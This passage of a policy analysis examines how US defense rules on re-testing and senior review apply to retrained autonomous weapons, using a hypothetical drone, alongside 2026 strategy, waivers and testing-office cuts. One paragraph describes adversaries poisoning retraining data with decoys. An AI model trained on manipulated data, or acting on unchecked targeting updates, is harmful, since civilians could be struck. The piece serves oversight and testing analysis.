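A tester who compared only the totals could report that nothing had degraded. But elsewhere the directive requires the service that owns a weapon to watch for changes that call for more testing, to maintain enough confidence that the weapon will keep avoiding "unintended engagements". These include attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. A strike on a civilian tanker is plainly such an attack, so the stricter reading is better.

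The directive defines the aim as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, without giving a number for "acceptable", while still meeting the mission's objectives. A version that avoided unintended engagements by never attacking anything would therefore not meet that aim.

### Proving that a weapon can be reprogrammed

The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system's autonomy algorithms on new data, so that they can correct any unintended behaviour in time. Before approving a new weapon for service, the reviewing officials must verify that the tests have shown this.

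This is sensible, because a commander whose weapon takes a year to correct must either use it with a known fault or go without it. The natural way to meet the requirement is a rehearsal, in which testers could give the drone's engineers unfamiliar images, such as launchers under snow, and time how long the engineers take to return a working version. The directive sets no limit on that time and, like the published figures for AMMO, doesn't specify whether it includes re-testing.

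### When a retrained weapon needs a new senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defences against incoming attacks.

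A modified version of an approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, so that the new version falls outside the scope of their approval. It is debatable whether several of the drone's changes meet this standard.

| Change to the drone | Argument for a new review | Argument against |
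|---|---|---|
| Retraining on launchers under nets | Nearly every weight may change, and the nets are a new countermeasure | The launchers, region and training method are the same |
| Patrolling a city instead of a desert | There are many more civilians nearby | The original approval may already cover cities |
| Attacking radar trucks as well | This is a new kind of target | The approval may cover air-defence vehicles in general |
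| Rounding the weights to fit a smaller processor | Some answers will change | Nothing about the mission or targets has changed |

The word "algorithms" causes the most difficulty. The manual's glossary defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. By that definition, retraining produces a new model but doesn't change the algorithm. The directive, however, refers to reprogramming algorithms on new data, which suggests that retraining does change them. The manual came out almost two years after the directive, and its glossary doesn't settle what the directive means.

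"Substantially" has no threshold either. Reviewers could count the test images on which the old and new versions disagree, but even a few disagreements could matter if they involve tankers.

The service that wants the new version first judges whether it needs a review, because the service has to submit any weapon that needs approval. A working group can advise on this, but only when asked. A service in a hurry has a reason to read the rule narrowly. Yet the broadest reading would be unworkable. If every retrained recogniser needed two rounds of approval from senior officials, the enemy could change its camouflage faster than the Pentagon could approve updates, and the requirement for rapid reprogramming would serve little purpose.

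In 2022, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed that reviewers approve the procedure for retraining a weapon's model rather than each retrained model.

The current directive seems to allow this, because the need for a new review depends on the scope of the old one. The officials who approve the drone could include a retraining procedure in that scope. The procedure might allow retraining on new images of the same launchers, require every version to obey the abort command in 300 out of 300 trials, and reject any version unless testers can show that it mistakes fewer than 1% of each type of civilian vehicle for launchers. The version that confused tankers with launchers would fail. A version that made no mistakes on the 150 tankers would also fail, because by the rule of three that result only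 supports an upper limit of about 2%. The testers would need about 300 tankers, and it is better to discover this before a war.

Allen's approach has the same weaknesses as medical change plans. Reviewers can approve only the kinds of changes they can foresee, and the organisation that wants the update usually runs the tests. With weapons, the enemy can also influence the new training data. An army that knows its opponent retrains on battlefield images could park decoys where drones will photograph them. A good procedure would also need rules about where images come from and who checks the labels. The manual already calls for tests of resistance to data poisoning, which is deliberate tampering with the data used to train or test a model.

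### Four kinds of dataset

The Department of Defense manual separates the data for each model into four sets.

| Dataset | What it is for | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model; never for judging its operational performance | Developers |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting the training settings | Developers |
| Test | Finding the finished model's abilities and limits | Developers and testers |
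| Independent test | Judging performance under realistic conditions, including unfamiliar and faulty inputs | Testers |

Both sides use the test set to measure the model in the same way. Developers never see the independent set, which under the manual must share no examples with the other three sets and is expected to grow over time.

Testers can use the existing independent test set to check whether the drone's new version still recognises launchers without nets. The set contains no launchers with nets, because nobody had seen any when testers put it together. Somebody therefore has to set aside some of the 400 new images for testing before the developers see them. The manual makes a "trusted agent", whom the programme manager and the test organisations choose together, responsible for maintaining the test data.

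If the images come from a drone's video, two neighbouring frames of the same launcher are different images but look almost identical, so splitting them between the training and test sets would be like testing a mine recogniser on the seabed it was trained on. The trusted agent would do better to hold back every image of certain launchers, or all the video from one flight.

### Triggers for new tests, and going back

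Each programme manager has to write the criteria for when their own system needs a new operational test after fielding. The manual contains no general list of events that require one. Test plans must also explain when and how often people retrain the models, and which regression tests follow. The overall test strategy must identify which measurements to repeat as the sensors, data or threats change.

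This makes sense, because different events matter for a drone than for a maintenance tool. But it also means the protection depends on how well the criteria are written. The drone's manager could require a new test after every retraining, after any change of camera, and whenever the drone misses more than 15% of known launchers in a week. A manager who wrote only "after significant changes" would leave as much room for argument as the directive does.

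The manual covers several technical problems that have also appeared in other fields. It warns that training twice on the same data can produce different models, and it has testers consider how compressing a model for new hardware affects it. It also recommends differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs and treats any inconsistency as a possible fault. Running the old and new recognisers on the same images and counting the negative flips is much the same method.

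Test organisations must help monitor systems in use and detect drift. The manual's examples include automatic alerts and the ability to go back to an earlier version or a safer mode. The earlier version of the drone's software can't detect launchers under nets, so going back to it would help the enemy. A safer mode could keep the new recogniser but require an operator to confirm each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. The operator might notice that the recogniser has mistaken a tanker for a launcher, if the picture is clear and the enemy isn't jamming the radio link.

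### Waivers for urgent need

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in a senior review can ask the deputy secretary to waive it. The waiver clause covers only the review requirements, so the duty in section 3 to re-test a changed weapon still applies. But with a waiver, the weapon can be fielded without the three reviewing officials first checking that its testing was good enough.

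Human Rights Watch (2023), together with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, urged the department to conduct its reviews transparently and to limit its use of waivers. Congress has since addressed part of this. Under the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation), the secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, explain the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. This means people outside the department would learn of the waiver, although a unit that retrained every week could field four more versions in those 30 days. The public may still not find out, because the law requires notice only to the committees and allows a classified annex.

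### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). It created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy requires officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including test, evaluation and certification, contracting, hiring and data sharing.

The directive and the manual are department policy, not statutes. The law requires some operational testing of major weapons, but the detailed rules on re-testing after a change are mostly in these two documents, so the board could probably waive those rules. That power would be broader than the urgent-need waiver, which leaves the tests in place. It is also unclear whether Congress would be told, because the notification law covers waivers "under" Directive 3000.09 and the department could argue that a waiver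 from the board isn't one of these. Nothing public shows that the board has waived a re-test of a weapon.

The strategy's best-known target is to be able to deploy the latest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of public release. The department's chief digital and AI office must arrange deliveries with suppliers to make this possible. Meeting the 30-day target is also to be a primary criterion when the department buys models.

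The strategy requires an arrangement that "enables" deployment within 30 days, but it does not order every new model to be in use by then. An official could meet the target by having a model installed and ready on day 20, and still keep it away from certain work until testers had finished. In practice, officials may face more pressure than the wording suggests. The strategy has the office report deployment speed every month for its seven leading projects, and it ties future funding to measures of how much people use a system and how it affects missions. It sets no comparable measure for errors that an update introduces.

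### The case for speed

The government's main argument is that slow deployment is dangerous too. The strategy describes military AI as a race and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon aims to collect feedback from operators within days and send updates faster than an enemy can adapt. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers such as testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

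This argument is strong for the drone, because launchers hidden under nets go undetected during every week of re-testing, and people may die as a result.

The argument is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot. The drone's engineers have a particular failure to correct and can measure whether they have fixed it. A new frontier model may be better on average without fixing anything a given unit needs fixed, and it replaces a model whose mistakes the unit has learned to spot. The change also goes beyond a few hundred new images. The new model may come from a different supplier, in which case nearly all the evidence about the old one is out of date.

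### The critics' case

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but object that the Pentagon has removed them without putting in place the staff, policies and facilities that rapid adoption needs. They argue that a single test before deployment is no longer enough because generative models do many tasks and change constantly, whereas older military AI usually did one task and stayed the same.

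They also think hurried evaluation could defeat its own purpose. If nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators may trust its fluent and precise recommendations too much. Or they may see it make a few bad mistakes and stop using it, and the department would then have gained nothing from deploying it early.

Their figures on reliability are less convincing. They come from a benchmark called HalluLens, on which frontier models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and used questions chosen to be difficult, so it is weak evidence about how often current models would mislead a military planner.

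Kane and Chaudhry also report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, in the 2026 campaign against Iran. The system generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. At that rate, an update that turned 1% of the suggestions from right to wrong, and corrected as many others, would add ten new wrong targets a day without changing the average accuracy. People would have little time to catch each one. This calculation is hypothetical and is not evidence that an untested update led to a mistaken strike in that campaign.

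### What testers can do in 30 days

A small team can compare the old and new models on stored questions, refusal tests and past failures in 30 days, if those tests already exist.

Trials with real crews and equipment take longer. The Navy's 2026 contest for mine-hunting systems, for example, allowed about seven weeks. To get both the speed and the evidence, the department could release a new model in stages according to risk. Staff could use it to summarise documents in the first month, while planners who choose targets could keep the previous version until testers finish an operational trial.

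The number of suppliers makes this harder. On 1 May 2026, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the department went from one to eight authorised suppliers of frontier models on its most highly classified networks. If each released a new model every three months, testers would receive 32 a year, or one every 11 days. With 30 days for each, they would usually be testing two or three at once, and they would need to test every model for every important use.

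### The June 2026 memorandum

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which calls for faster adoption of AI and rigorous testing. It requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. In July, while the update was pending, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

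The 90 days ended on 3 September. No replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide, though the department may have finished a new version without publishing it. The memorandum also requires agencies to make their other policies consistent with it, which could change the manual.

The 30-day figure comes from the January strategy. Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum mandates deployment of new models within a month, but its public text contains no such deadline. The text does call for making frontier models available "without delay" and mentions a classified annex.

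Two of the memorandum's provisions could improve re-testing. Under the first, suppliers must not be able to materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If contracts enforce this, testers will know when a model has changed, which customers of commercial AI services often don't. The second gives the secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which must cover "sustainment", the period when a system is already in use. These methods might fill part of the gap that the manual leaves for generative AI, but the government may keep some of them classified.

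Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for not naming an office responsible for assurance or directing money to it. The criticism is fair about carrying out the tests, but the memorandum does name the officials who must write the methods. It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, though the range depends on Congress providing the money.

### Whether testing capacity has kept pace

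The public evidence suggests that it has not. The clearest sign is the ordered and proposed cuts to DOT&E, the office that directs re-testing under the directive and wrote the manual. Hegseth ordered a large cut to its staff in May 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request made in 2026 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

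These cuts don't reduce the number of tests by the same proportion, because test organisations in the armed services plan and run most operational tests. DOT&E sets standards, approves test plans for the programmes it oversees and evaluates the results. Automation can also make up for some lost staff. But the office's judgement is particularly important after a retraining, because the directive leaves so much open to judgement, such as what "appropriate" testing means for the drone's new recogniser and whether a change in the state transition matrix requires a new trial of the whole system. With fewer people, the office will probably examine fewer of these decisions, and the services that want the updates will make more of them alone.

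Kane and Chaudhry found no growth in evaluation staff, facilities or legal capacity to match the increase from one supplier to eight. They also report that the department missed its own July deadline for initial demonstrations of its leading AI projects and had made no statement about their status. The missed deadline is weak evidence about testing, since many things can delay a demonstration, but the lack of a statement makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the new approach is working.

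The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would give DOT&E more work. It would write the directive's review process into law, specify criteria for testing, and require the office to ensure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. If Congress passed these provisions, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive their requirements, because they would be statutory. But if Congress also accepted the proposed cut, DOT&E would have to do this extra work on a third of its budget.

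The draft would also require autonomous systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and would set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If every entry included the model version in use, the central record could help the department assess harm to civilians after each update instead of once for the whole weapon. Investigators could then see, for example, that near misses involving fuel tankers began with the version trained to recognise nets.
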